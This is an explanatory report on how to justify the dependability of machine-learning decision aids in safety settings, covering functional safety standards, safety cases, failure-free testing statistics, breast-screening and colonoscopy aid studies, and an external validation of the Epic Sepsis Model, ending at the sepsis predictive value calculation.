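# Justifying the dependability of safety decision support systems that use machine learning

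## What has to be justified and what counts as evidence

A decision support system gives information or advice to a person who makes the decision. Some of these decisions affect safety. For example, a radiologist decides whether to recall a woman after a screening mammogram, an inspector decides whether to accept a weld in a nuclear plant, and a doctor decides whether to change a treatment. Computers have advised on such decisions for decades. Today these systems often include a learned component, whose behaviour comes from a model fitted to data by machine learning instead of from rules written by an engineer.

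The decision is the output that matters for safety, and the person and the decision support system produce it together, as a joint system. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from the British engineering institution, similarly describes AI systems as often a pairing of machine and user. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report to guide American research, mentions work that models the human and the machine as a single team and tries to hold the team's behaviour to a target level of risk. Even with a good model, the joint system can perform poorly if the person ignores correct warnings or follows wrong ones. A mediocre model can still help if it errs on different cases from the person, which reliability researchers have expressed in terms of probabilities for breast screening.

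Dependability is the ability to deliver a service that people can justifiably trust. It covers reliability (the service is consistently correct), safety (it does not lead to serious harm) and availability (it is there when someone needs it). A system can have one of these properties and lack another. For example, a hospital alarm that sounds all day never misses a patient, but staff soon stop listening to it. The trust must also be justified. Users may trust a system that has not earned it, so their confidence is not evidence that the system is dependable.

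### Models that act and models that inform

In *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*, Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues, engineers at the French railway safety authority (EPSF), distinguish uses in which the model's output triggers a safety action from uses in which it only informs an operator. This distinction is useful well beyond railways. A driverless train that reads a trackside signal and brakes is in the first group, even if a conventional, already approved program makes the final decision, so long as that program works from the learned component's output and no person routinely looks at that output first. A system that analyses rails for cracks and proposes maintenance is in the second group.

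Having a person between the model and the action does not make an advisory system safe by construction, because that person can examine only what the system reports. When the system reports a condition that is not present (a false alarm), the operator can look at the rail and reject the report. But as Boucault and colleagues point out, the operator gets no chance to take a critical look when the system fails to report a condition that is present (a miss). Unless the operator also inspects every rail independently, an advisory system is effectively automatic with respect to misses.

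Human review can also fail to catch false alarms because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or overlook what it did not report. An operator who has days to respond can consult specialists with other tools, but one who has seconds must rely on their own skill and the tools at hand. Boucault and colleagues therefore want the skills and tools for critical examination to be a separate requirement.

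### How functional safety guidance classes a use

Functional safety is the engineering discipline that deals with safety functions, such as emergency shutdowns, which bring equipment into a safe state or keep it there to protect against a specific hazardous event. The current international guidance on AI in this field is *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually cited as TR 5469, which the standards bodies ISO and IEC published on 8 January 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). According to TR 5469, mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and some forbid it.

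ISO and IEC give an example scheme with two axes. One is the usage level, which depends on where the AI is used and whether it can make decisions automatically.

| Usage level | Where the AI sits | Automated decisions possible? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-relevant system as it runs | Yes |
| A2 | In the safety-relevant system as it runs, for example for diagnostics | No |
| B1 | Only in the development of that system | Yes, by the function so developed |
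| B2 | Only in the development of that system | No |
| C | Outside the safety function, with a possible indirect effect on it | Not part of the test |
| D | Outside the safety function, with enough separation to have no effect on it | Not part of the test |

The other axis is the technology class. In Class I, engineers can develop and review the AI under existing functional safety standards. In Class II, they can do so only in part and must use additional methods for the rest. For Class III, no known methods would reduce the risk enough. A deep neural network is likely to fall in Class II or III, although the software libraries that execute it may be Class I. The class doesn't matter at Level D, because existing ways of reducing risk suffice. Level D is also the only level at which the scheme allows the AI to keep learning in use. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to seek a Level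 D classification.

A recent case shows how the label is applied and where it can be disputed. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a tool for operators who oversee the transfer of compressed hydrogen to a ship. If hydrogen leaks, one model estimates the leakage rate from early sensor readings and another forecasts how the gas will spread, with confidence bounds. An independent emergency shutdown, run by a conventional controller, still triggers when the gas reaches the concentration at which it can burn. The shutdown is a guard, meaning a simpler, separately justified component that checks or limits what a learned component can cause. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin class their tool as Level D because the shutdown is separate from it.

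That classification seems generous. The hydrogen tool is meant to let operators act early enough to avoid the shutdown, and TR 5469's example of Level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. By that example, the tool is Level C. The guard would work equally well at either level, but at Level C the developer could no longer let the models learn in service and would have to address the technology class.

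Many medical uses have no such guard. Functional safety, as ISO and IEC define it, includes non-technical measures. In breast screening, the radiologist's judgement is itself the safeguard, so it is hard to argue that advice shaping that judgement has no effect on the safeguard. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, human oversight sometimes fails to reduce risk enough and can add new risk. In its example, a driver who does not know about black ice is puzzled by how carefully an autonomous car is driving and takes over.

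The TS 22440 series, now in preparation, is a successor to TR 5469. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint working group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing it. TR 5469 only describes methods, but Part 1 of the new series is to contain requirements. These are to apply alongside existing functional safety standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project entry. The comment period for the draft of Part 3, the worked examples in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed on 11 April 2026. Flehmig and colleagues still describe the standard as under development.

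### Hazards and safety cases

A hazard is a state of the system or its surroundings that can lead to harm. Risk combines the probability and severity of that harm, and nobody can eliminate it. In the National Academies report, a system is safe when its risk is below what society will tolerate in that setting, and the tolerable level differs between, for example, a military and a commercial flight of the same aircraft.

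Hazards arise from the whole system, so they determine which of a model's errors matter. Boucault and colleagues imagine a train whose camera feeds a classifier with six outputs. "Human", "animal", "tree" and "rock" all trigger the emergency brake, "no obstacle" changes nothing, and "smoke" makes the train run at full permitted speed to get clear of a fire. The train still brakes if the classifier mistakes a person for a tree, but speeds up if it mistakes a person for smoke. A single accuracy figure over the six labels would weight both errors equally.

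A safety case is the usual way to set out why a system is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) takes its definition from the British Ministry of Defence. In substance, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Its four parts are the objectives, which state what would count as safe enough; the arguments, which explain why the system meets the objectives; the evidence, which supports the arguments; and the scope, which sets the conditions under which the case holds. The system is presumed unsafe at the start. Showing that the developer followed good practice is not sufficient unless the case also explains why that practice was enough.

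Safety cases spread after industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics objected that fixed design rules did not push developers to assess their systems comprehensively. Other critics argue that an adequate safety case is very hard to write or review and that a poor one gives false assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do.

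The argument is built from claims, which are statements, true or false, that some well-defined property stays within stated limits. "The aid finds cracks well" is too vague to be a claim, but "On this line's rails, with this sensor, the aid misses fewer than 1 in 100 cracks longer than 10 millimetres" would qualify. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), a paper from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, follows earlier work in identifying three sources of doubt about a claim. The context may be wrong, for instance if the line has a type of rail that nobody listed. The evidence may be unsound, for instance if the inspectors who labelled the test images overlooked cracks themselves. Or the claim may not follow from the evidence, even if the evidence is good. A reason to doubt any of these is called a defeater, and much of reviewing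 a safety case is looking for defeaters and asking what the developer has done about them.

### Where a learned component strains the argument

The argument for conventional software is that if the rules are complete, correctly coded and correctly executed, the result will be as expected. Reviewers can check each step. A learned component also has rules, but they contain parameters, sometimes millions of them, whose values are set by training. The answer can therefore be wrong even when every rule is correctly coded. The IET guide describes this as a gap in showing that AI complies with conventional good practice, which developers will have to close with other arguments.

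Part of the trouble is that there is no full specification. Developers use machine learning largely for tasks that nobody can specify. No engineer can describe a pedestrian in terms of pixel values, for example. The training data and the measure of error that training minimises take the place of a specification, so a tester has no list of individual requirements to trace tests back to. The Fraunhofer paper borrows the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they have specified.

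The reasoning is also hard to inspect. In conventional safety software, engineers usually give each hazard its own countermeasure and design the countermeasures not to interfere, so they can test each one separately. If a learned component misses a type of crack, engineers may add pictures of such cracks to the training data, but nobody can predict how that will affect the detection of other cracks. Testers also cannot rely on the program's structure, which in ordinary software roughly matches the structure of the problem. Software that explains a model's outputs helps somewhat, but ISO and IEC note that an explanation can be clear and coherent but still inaccurate.

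A model also depends on its data. It cannot learn anything missing from the data, and it learns the rest imperfectly. If the labels are wrong, it learns the errors. Data also become outdated. Boucault and colleagues mention sensor wear, a windscreen with a different tint in front of the camera, and new housings for signal lights, any of which could degrade a model that was accurate when it entered service.

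The severity of this problem depends on the model. An engineer can examine a simple linear formula, compare it with existing knowledge in the field, and treat it much like any other software. For complex neural networks, the Fraunhofer paper found no industry consensus in 2023 on which evaluation methods are sufficient. Structured attempts to settle this include AMLAS, a published method for building the safety argument alongside the component.

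### Measures of performance

Most evidence about a learned component consists of counts of right and wrong answers. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the system reports; the rest are misses. Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that the system does not report; the rest are false alarms. Positive predictive value is the share of reports that are correct, which is what the person receiving them experiences.

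Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. For example, a hypothetical test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, given to 10,000 people of whom 100 are ill, would find 90 of the ill and miss 10. It would also raise 990 false alarms among the 9,900 who are well, so only 90 of its 1,080 positive reports, about 8%, would be correct. If 1,000 of the 10,000 were ill, the same test would produce 900 correct positive reports and 900 false ones, a positive predictive value of 50%. A developer may therefore tune a system in a hospital full of very sick patients and then sell it to another hospital where most of its alarms are false.

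Many models produce a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which the system raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold increases sensitivity but also produces more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate (one minus specificity) for every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen case with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. A safety case needs the numbers of misses and false alarms at the threshold in use, and the AUROC does not provide them because it averages over all thresholds.

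All these figures describe a particular set of data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use. The inputs may change, as with the tinted windscreen, or the right answer for a given input may change. In an example from TR 5469, a model estimates how close a worker can safely stand to a machine. If the machine then runs faster, the old distances are no longer safe, although the sensor readings look the same. The standard check is external validation, which tests the model on data from places or periods not used in its development.

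### What a run of failure-free tests supports

Boucault and colleagues list among their open questions how many tests would be statistically significant for a given safety objective. For the simplest case there is an exact answer. Suppose the system fails on each test with some unknown probability, independently of the other tests. If that probability is p, the chance of passing one test is 1 − p and the chance of passing n in a row is (1 − p)^n. If the true probability is higher than p, a clean run is less likely still. So if

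(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05,

a system with a failure probability of p or worse would get through all n tests at most one time in twenty. When a system does get through, the tester may claim with 95% confidence that its failure probability is below p. Taking logarithms (and reversing the inequality, because the logarithm of 1 − p is negative) gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.01 the right-hand side is 298.07, so the claim requires 299 tests. For p = 0.001 it is 2,994.2, so the claim requires 2,995. In general n is about 3/p, so reducing p tenfold requires about ten times as many tests. The National Academies put the fatality risk of commercial jets in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights. Supporting a figure that low with failure-free trials alone would take about 27 million trials.

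A single failure invalidates the run unless the tester planned beforehand to allow for one, in which case supporting p = 0.01 takes 473 tests. The tester cannot repair the model after a failure and continue the count, because the repaired model is a new one. The bound applies to a frozen model, meaning one that has stopped learning and whose version is fixed.

The arithmetic is more secure than the assumptions about the tests. The tests must also follow the demand profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in real use, and someone must know the right answer to each. They can easily fail to be independent, as 299 images of ten welds are far from 299 independent tests. If the failure at issue is a missed condition, only cases with that condition can reveal it, so where one person in a hundred is ill, finding 299 such cases means screening about 30,000 people. On the scale of uncertainty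 that the Fraunhofer paper adopts, a confidence figure of this kind addresses the lower levels. Doubts about whether the evidence is complete, or whether anyone has understood the structure of the situation, belong to higher levels.

### Four separate claims

Anyone who proposes that a hospital or a plant should rely on a learned component in decision support is making four claims, often in one breath:

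1. The model performs well on test data.
2. It performs well here, on the patients, welds or flights of the place that will use it.
3. The joint system decides better than the person did without it.
4. All of this will last.

Each claim about the system needs different evidence. A test on data that the developer set aside can support the claim that the model performs well. The claim that it performs well locally needs external validation, preferably at the site itself. Showing that the system improves decisions requires comparing decisions made with and without it, by the kind of people who will use it and under similar pressure. Testing the model alone cannot show this. The claim that these results will last needs monitoring after the system enters service, and rules on who may change the model and what they must then retest.

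The hydrogen tool is a fair example of how much one study can justify. Its concentration forecasts were off by about 0.018 on average, which is decent evidence of performance given that the sensors have a precision of 0.01. However, the data came from releases in an open-ended rectangular channel, because Flehmig and colleagues knew of no open dataset from a ship's tank connection space, where operators would use the tool. They write only that the forecasts may give operators early information and potentially support preventive action, not that operators would make better decisions. Their work also did not cover the component that would keep the models valid as conditions change.

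## How a reader and a computer aid fail together in breast screening

The claim that a person decides better with a system than without it has a long history in breast screening. Researchers built a probability model of the reader and the computer aid working together, then collected data for it.

In screening, a reader (usually a radiologist or a specially trained radiographer) examines X-ray images of a woman's breasts (mammograms) and decides whether to recall her for further tests. Computer-aided detection software analyses the same images and marks features that might indicate cancer with "prompts". The reader has to notice such a feature and then judge how suspicious it is. The software's makers intend it to help only with noticing. The mammography studies below used the R2 ImageChecker M1000, an American product whose developers trained its algorithm on past cases. *Use of computer-aided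 detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) cites evaluations in which the product prompted up to 90% of cancers but placed about two prompts on each case. Nearly all of those prompts are false alarms, because fewer than 1% of screened women have cancer.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, modelled the reader and the aid as two components of one system. A medical trial usually treats the pair as a black box and counts errors with and without the aid. But to keep trials short, researchers include a far higher proportion of cancers than real screening does, so the results may not carry over to the clinic. Strigini and colleagues wanted a model whose parts researchers could measure in a trial and recombine for other conditions. They modelled only missed cancers, so every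 probability below concerns women who have cancer.

### Two detectors in parallel

The instructions for the aid suggest an obvious model. The reader examines the films alone, then looks at the prompts, and gives every feature that either of them picked up the same attention. Detection then fails only if both overlook the cancer, much as a fire goes unnoticed only if both smoke detectors in a room fail. Judging the feature is up to the reader alone. Let M be the event that the aid does not prompt the cancer, D the event that the reader overlooks it, and C the event that the reader misjudges it after someone or something has pointed it out. If these events are independent,

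P(miss) = P(M) P(D) + P(C) [1 − P(M) P(D)].

This would be very convenient. Researchers could measure the reader and the aid separately, without ever putting them together, and multiply.

Strigini and colleagues did not expect independence to hold. Even if the reader and the aid work separately on each film, their failures can be correlated across films:

P(both overlook) = P(M) P(D) + covariance.

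The covariance measures how far the films that are hard for the aid are also hard for the reader. It is positive if the same cancers tend to be hard for both, and negative if each tends to find the cancers that the other overlooks. The model does not determine which is true. Suppose half of all cancers are plain, and the reader and the aid each overlook 5% of them, while the other half are faint, and each overlooks 45%. Each then overlooks 25% of cancers overall. Multiplying the two overall rates suggests that both overlook the same cancer in 6.25% of cases. The true figure is 10.25%, the average of 0.25% for plain cancers and 20.25% for faint ones, and the covariance is the difference of 4 percentage points.

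Data from a British trial of the R2 aid show the same thing on a larger scale. Fifty readers judged 180 sets of mammograms, 60 of them with cancer, once with the aid and once without. Without it, they got 741 of 2,994 decisions about cancers wrong (24.7%). Alberdi and colleagues found that 314 of these errors concerned cancers that the aid had prompted correctly. The other 427, or 14.3% of all the decisions, concerned cancers that the aid had also missed. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, count 15 of the 60 cancers as missed by the aid, so if readers and the aid failed independently, both would fail in about 6% of decisions. (Another tabulation in the same paper implies 19 misses, which would raise this figure to 8%.) The readers' errors are in the whole decision, not only in noticing the cancer, but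 they are still hard to reconcile with independence.

Adding the covariance would correct that part of the formula, but Strigini and colleagues had other doubts about the parallel model. Nobody can observe where noticing ends and judging begins, so D and C can't be measured separately. Readers may also judge a feature differently when the software found it, or search less thoroughly because they expect prompts. Measurements of readers working alone would then be the wrong values to use in the formula.

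### The reader after the aid

Strigini and colleagues therefore turned to a sequential model, which assumes much less. The reader receives the films and the prompts together and produces a decision. The model asks only how often that decision is wrong when the aid has succeeded and how often when it has failed. With HF for a miss by the reader, MS for success by the aid and MF for its failure,

P(HF) = P(HF | MS) P(MS) + P(HF | MF) P(MF).

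This holds whatever the reader does with the prompts, because it is simply a rule of probability. To use it for prediction, the analyst sorts cases into classes whose members are about equally hard for the reader and about equally hard for the aid, and applies the formula to each class. If p(x) is the share of class x in the demand profile,

P(HF) = Σ p(x) [P(HF | MS, x) P(MS | x) + P(HF | MF, x) P(MF | x)].

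Strigini and colleagues illustrated this with two classes. The numbers are invented, though they describe the orders of magnitude as realistic.

| Class | Share in trial | Share in field | Aid misses | Reader misses if aid succeeds | Reader misses if aid fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Difficult | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

For an easy cancer, the joint system's miss probability is 0.93 × 0.14 + 0.07 × 0.18 = 0.143. For a difficult one, it is 0.59 × 0.40 + 0.41 × 0.90 = 0.605. In the trial, where 20% of cancers are difficult, the average is 0.8 × 0.143 + 0.2 × 0.605 = 0.235. In the field, where difficult cancers are half as common, the average for the same readers and aid is 0.189. A trial report that gave only the average would overstate the miss probability in the clinic by about a quarter, even though the measurements were correct.

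### Which improvements to the aid matter

Suppose the developers can cut the aid's misses tenfold in one class of cases. Easy cancers seem the natural target because they make up nine-tenths of the cases in the field.

| Version of the aid | Joint misses, trial | Joint misses, field |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.235 | 0.189 |
| Ten times fewer misses on easy cancers | 0.233 | 0.187 |
| Ten times fewer misses on difficult cancers | 0.198 | 0.171 |
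| No misses at all | 0.192 | 0.166 |

The first three rows are from Strigini and colleagues, and the last follows from their formula. Improving the aid tenfold on easy cancers barely helps, because readers find most of those cancers even without a prompt.

With the field mix of easy and difficult cancers, the original aid alone misses 10.4% of cancers. Improving it on easy cancers lowers that to 4.7%, while improving it on difficult cancers lowers it only to 6.7%. A developer who chose by the aid's own sensitivity would therefore pick the improvement on easy cancers, even though it helps patients less.

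The difference comes from a quantity that Strigini and colleagues call t(x), the reader's miss probability when the aid fails minus the reader's miss probability when it succeeds:

t(x) = P(HF | MF, x) − P(HF | MS, x).

It is 0.04 for easy cancers and 0.50 for difficult ones. The formula then becomes

P(HF) = Σ p(x) [P(HF | MS, x) + P(MF | x) t(x)].

Within a class, the joint miss probability is a linear function of the aid's miss probability, with slope t(x). If the aid never missed a cancer, the joint miss probability would be P(HF | MS, x), the share of cancers that readers fail to recall even with a correct prompt. Improving the aid cannot reduce the joint miss probability below this floor unless the readers also change. In the example, the floor in the field is 0.166, so improving the aid alone can reduce the original miss probability of 0.189 by at most 0.023.

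Averages of the aid's misses and of t(x) are not enough to work out the total either. Taking expectations over the classes,

P(HF) = E[P(HF | MS, x)] + P(MF) E[t(x)] + cov(P(MF | x), t(x)).

For the original aid in the field, these terms are 0.166, 0.009 and 0.014. The covariance is larger than the product of the averages because the aid fails most often on the cancers where the reader most needs it. So a developer does best to improve the aid on cancers that are reasonably common and have a high t(x).

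t(x) is hard to measure because it depends on how cancers are grouped into classes. Suppose one class contains some cancers that the reader and the aid both always find and some that both always miss. Then t(x) is 1, as if the reader followed the aid blindly, even if the reader never looked at a prompt. Strigini and colleagues warn that distinguishing blind reliance from a mix of easy and hard cancers would require finer classes and possibly much larger trials. t(x) also doesn't measure the benefit of having an aid over having none, since a reader whose aid fails may do better or worse than a reader without one.

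### What readers do when the prompts are wrong

The British trial included few cancers that the aid had missed, so it provided little information about P(HF | MF). Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore assembled 60 new cases for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). They chose the cases so that 30 had cancer and the aid had missed 20 of those. It had marked only the wrong places on 11 of the 20 and nothing on the other 9. Twenty readers from the earlier trial judged the set with the prompts, without being told that the aid would perform far worse than before.

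The readers recalled 52% of the cancers, compared with an average of 76% with the aid in the earlier trial. Difficult films might have explained the lower rate, so the researchers asked 19 other readers to judge the same films without prompts. Those readers recalled 68% of the cancers.

| Cases, by the aid's output | Correct decisions with the aid | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked (10) | 81% | 90% |
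| Cancer, marked only in wrong places (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks (9) | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, falsely marked (12) | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no marks (18) | 94% | 88% |

Six experienced readers from the second group later re-examined the cancers, knowing where each one was. From their answers, the researchers judged that six cancers were probably invisible on the films. The gap was smaller without those six, with figures of 61% with the aid and 73% without it. For cancers with no marks, the figures were 33% and 54%.

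The researchers did not randomly assign readers to use the aid, which weakens the comparison. They planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. The readers without the aid also recalled more cases of every kind, including healthy women and cancers that the aid had marked correctly, so they may have been more cautious to begin with. That could account for part of the gap. But the gap was widest for cancers with no marks, where a misleading aid would do the most damage. These results don't show how often this happens in a clinic, because half of the cases were cancers and the aid had missed two-thirds of those cancers.

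### Gains and losses that cancel out

The British trial itself had found no significant effect of the aid on readers' sensitivity or specificity. This was disappointing because, by Alberdi and colleagues' calculation, sensitivity would have risen by 10.5 percentage points if readers had recalled every cancer that the aid prompted and kept all their correct unaided decisions.

The 2005 paper checks one possible explanation, that readers ignored the prompts, by comparing what the same reader decided about the same cancer with and without the aid. For cancers that the aid prompted correctly, 147 decisions were better with the aid and 113 were worse. For cancers that it missed, 73 were better and 89 were worse. That is a net gain of 18 correct decisions out of almost 3,000, which would hardly change a trial average. Experts sometimes change their minds between two readings of a film, so some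 of these changes are random. But the balance of better and worse decisions depended on whether the aid was right (p = 0.027), which suggests that readers were not ignoring it.

Povyakalo and colleagues then examined which readers and which cancers accounted for the gains and losses. They measured a cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without the aid, and a reader's skill as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, also without the aid. A reader who recalls women at random has a skill of 0, and a perfect reader has a skill of 1. They used regression to estimate the chance of a correct recall, with and without prompts, for each combination of skill and difficulty.

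With the aid, the 44 less skilled readers' sensitivity for the 45 easier cancers rose by 0.016 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.028), while the 6 most skilled readers' sensitivity for the 15 difficult cancers fell by 0.145 (0.034 to 0.257). The aid prompted only 27% of these difficult cancers, fewer than the 40% that the most skilled readers had recalled without it.

However, this loss is estimated from only 90 decisions, made by six readers on 15 cancers, so a fall of 0.145 is about 13 decisions. Povyakalo and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and they chose the dividing lines between groups after looking at the estimated effects, which tends to exaggerate the contrast. Regression to the mean could also explain some of the loss, because people picked for doing well on one occasion tend to do less well on the next, with or without an aid. Povyakalo and colleagues discount this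 because skill, as they measured it, was not significantly correlated with sensitivity, but the p-value was 0.08, so this is only partly reassuring. For the cancers, though, regression to the mean would produce the opposite of what they found. Films that looked hardest on the unaided reading should have looked somewhat easier on the aided one, but for the skilled readers they became harder.

None of these numbers describes current products, and modern randomised screening trials compare whole decisions made with newer systems. The British result is still a reason for caution when interpreting an average that shows no effect. If the gains and losses are real, the same aid could do net harm in a clinic with better readers or harder cases.

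### The trouble with "over-reliance"

A person can make more errors with an aid without trusting it at all, so these readers did not necessarily rely on it too much. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, object to the terms "over-reliance" and "complacency". Both terms imply that the operator's attitude is at fault, which makes more training seem the obvious remedy.

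An aid that finds more cancers usually also produces more false alarms. Readers have to examine and dismiss each one, which takes time and attention away from the rest of the film. They can overlook a correct prompt because it sits among several that are obviously wrong. Readers may also become stricter about recalling patients for borderline features that have no prompt, because they know that the aid will add recalls and that a screening programme can handle only so many.

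A reader can rationally treat the absence of prompts as evidence against cancer. Suppose that 1 woman in 100 has cancer and that the aid leaves 7% of cancers and 30% of healthy cases unmarked, roughly as it did in the British trial. Among 10,000 women, 7 with cancer and 2,970 without would have unmarked films. An unmarked film therefore lowers the probability of cancer from 1% to about 0.24%. A reader who learned this from experience would be right to rely on it, but would have been badly misled in the 2004 experiment, where 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers.

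Direct observation suggests that readers use prompts this way. When researchers asked readers to think aloud, some cited the lack of a prompt as a reason not to recall a patient. One reader said that without the prompt she would probably have let a case go, but that she would now recall it. The aid was influencing how readers judged features they had already noticed, which its makers never intended. Alberdi and colleagues consider this explanation better supported than the idea that readers paid less attention, for which they found no evidence in the trial or the follow-up studies.

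The choice of remedy depends on which mechanism is causing the errors. A clinic could require readers to record a provisional decision before they see the prompts. That should help if they are cutting their search short, but it does nothing about a raised threshold and adds to the time pressure. The 2005 paper also suggests tuning the aid towards the cancers that readers tend to miss, or occasionally inserting invented cases with wrong prompts to remind readers how the aid fails. Even an aid that helps on average may shift risk from some patients to others, for example between age groups, and Alberdi and colleagues think designers should check for that too.

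### When the reader changes

The straight line in the model depends on readers responding to the aid's successes and failures as they did before the aid changed. Strigini and colleagues claim this only for small changes. They argue that readers might not notice a modest improvement, because cancers are rare in screening and an aid misses few of them. With larger changes, or over a longer time, readers may become less attentive, or better at spotting the aid's errors. Clinicians' responses to unsafe treatment advice raise a similar question about how much the advice changes the clinicians.

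A small change in readers' behaviour can cancel most of the benefit of a better aid. The aid with ten times fewer misses on difficult cancers reduced joint misses in the field from 0.189 to 0.171. If readers became slightly less careful and missed 16% instead of 14% of the easy cancers that the aid prompted, the figure would rise back to 0.187.

The best-known evidence that an aid changes its users comes from another kind of screening, colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced a detection aid in late 2021 and then switched it on or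 off according to the date. They compared the detection rate in examinations done without the aid in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

The unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but this difference was not statistically significant. The number of advanced adenomas found hardly changed.

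Omer Ahmad of University College London, quoted in Healthcare in Europe, called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. The design is too weak to support that claim. It is a before-and-after comparison, and the later patients were younger (median age 59 instead of 62) and included more men. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age only as under or over 60, so some of the effect of the age difference may remain. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for American gastroenterologists, adds that they did not report withdrawal time, the time the endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel on the way out, which strongly affects detection. It is also unclear whether all of the later unaided patients were allocated by date. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists seasonal variation and other trends over time as further possible explanations.

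If the effect is real, it also makes the trials that favour these aids harder to interpret. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which aids raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. Part of this gain could reflect worse detection in the comparison group, if the endoscopists who did the unaided examinations used the aid on other days. Zhou thinks this explanation is hard to support without checking how each trial was set up, which seems right.

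A Norwegian trial then tested for lasting loss of skill and did not find it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the aid, while they used it, and after its removal. They measured the share of examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a less well validated measure than adenoma detection. For the six experienced endoscopists, the rate was 28.3% before the aid, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven inexperienced endoscopists, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the aid and then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment, this final rate did not differ significantly from their rate before the aid.

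This is weaker evidence against the Polish finding than it looks. The experienced Norwegians gained nothing from the aid, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The inexperienced ones had well over a year in which to improve anyway, and some of them did very few examinations in the last phase. The most important difference between the studies is that the Polish endoscopists were still using the aid on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues, who share a co-author with the Polish study, suggest that the loss may fade once the aid is gone. That would not help a hospital whose aid is sometimes out of order, or installed in only some of its rooms, because its endoscopists, like the Polish ones, would still be using the aid some of the time.

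## Sepsis alarms tested outside their developer's data

A hospital that buys a machine-learning component needs to know that it works on the hospital's own patients and will keep working. Hundreds of American hospitals were using one such component, the Epic Sepsis Model, before independent researchers published a test of it.

Sepsis is a response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early antibiotics improve survival, so an alarm that warns clinicians a few hours sooner could save lives. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018. It was a penalised logistic regression, which adds up weighted items from the patient's record and turns the sum into a score from 0 to 100. The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes and alerts staff when it reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. Epic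 built the model on 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that 170 customers were using it by 2021.

### The Michigan validation

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the alarm at Michigan Medicine, which had no part in developing it. They studied 27,697 adults across 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019.

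No single test confirms sepsis, so researchers have to define it from the patient's record. Wong and colleagues counted a hospitalisation as sepsis if it met the surveillance definition of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if the patient had a diagnosis code together with two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours. By these criteria, 2,552 hospitalisations (6.6%) involved sepsis.

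The AUROC was 0.63, against the 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. At a threshold of 6, the published totals give these counts:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity was therefore 33% and specificity 83%, and the alarm flagged 18% of hospitalisations. The positive predictive value follows from sensitivity, specificity and prevalence:

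PPV = (0.33 × 0.066) / (0.33 × 0.066 + 0.17 × 0.934) = 0.12.

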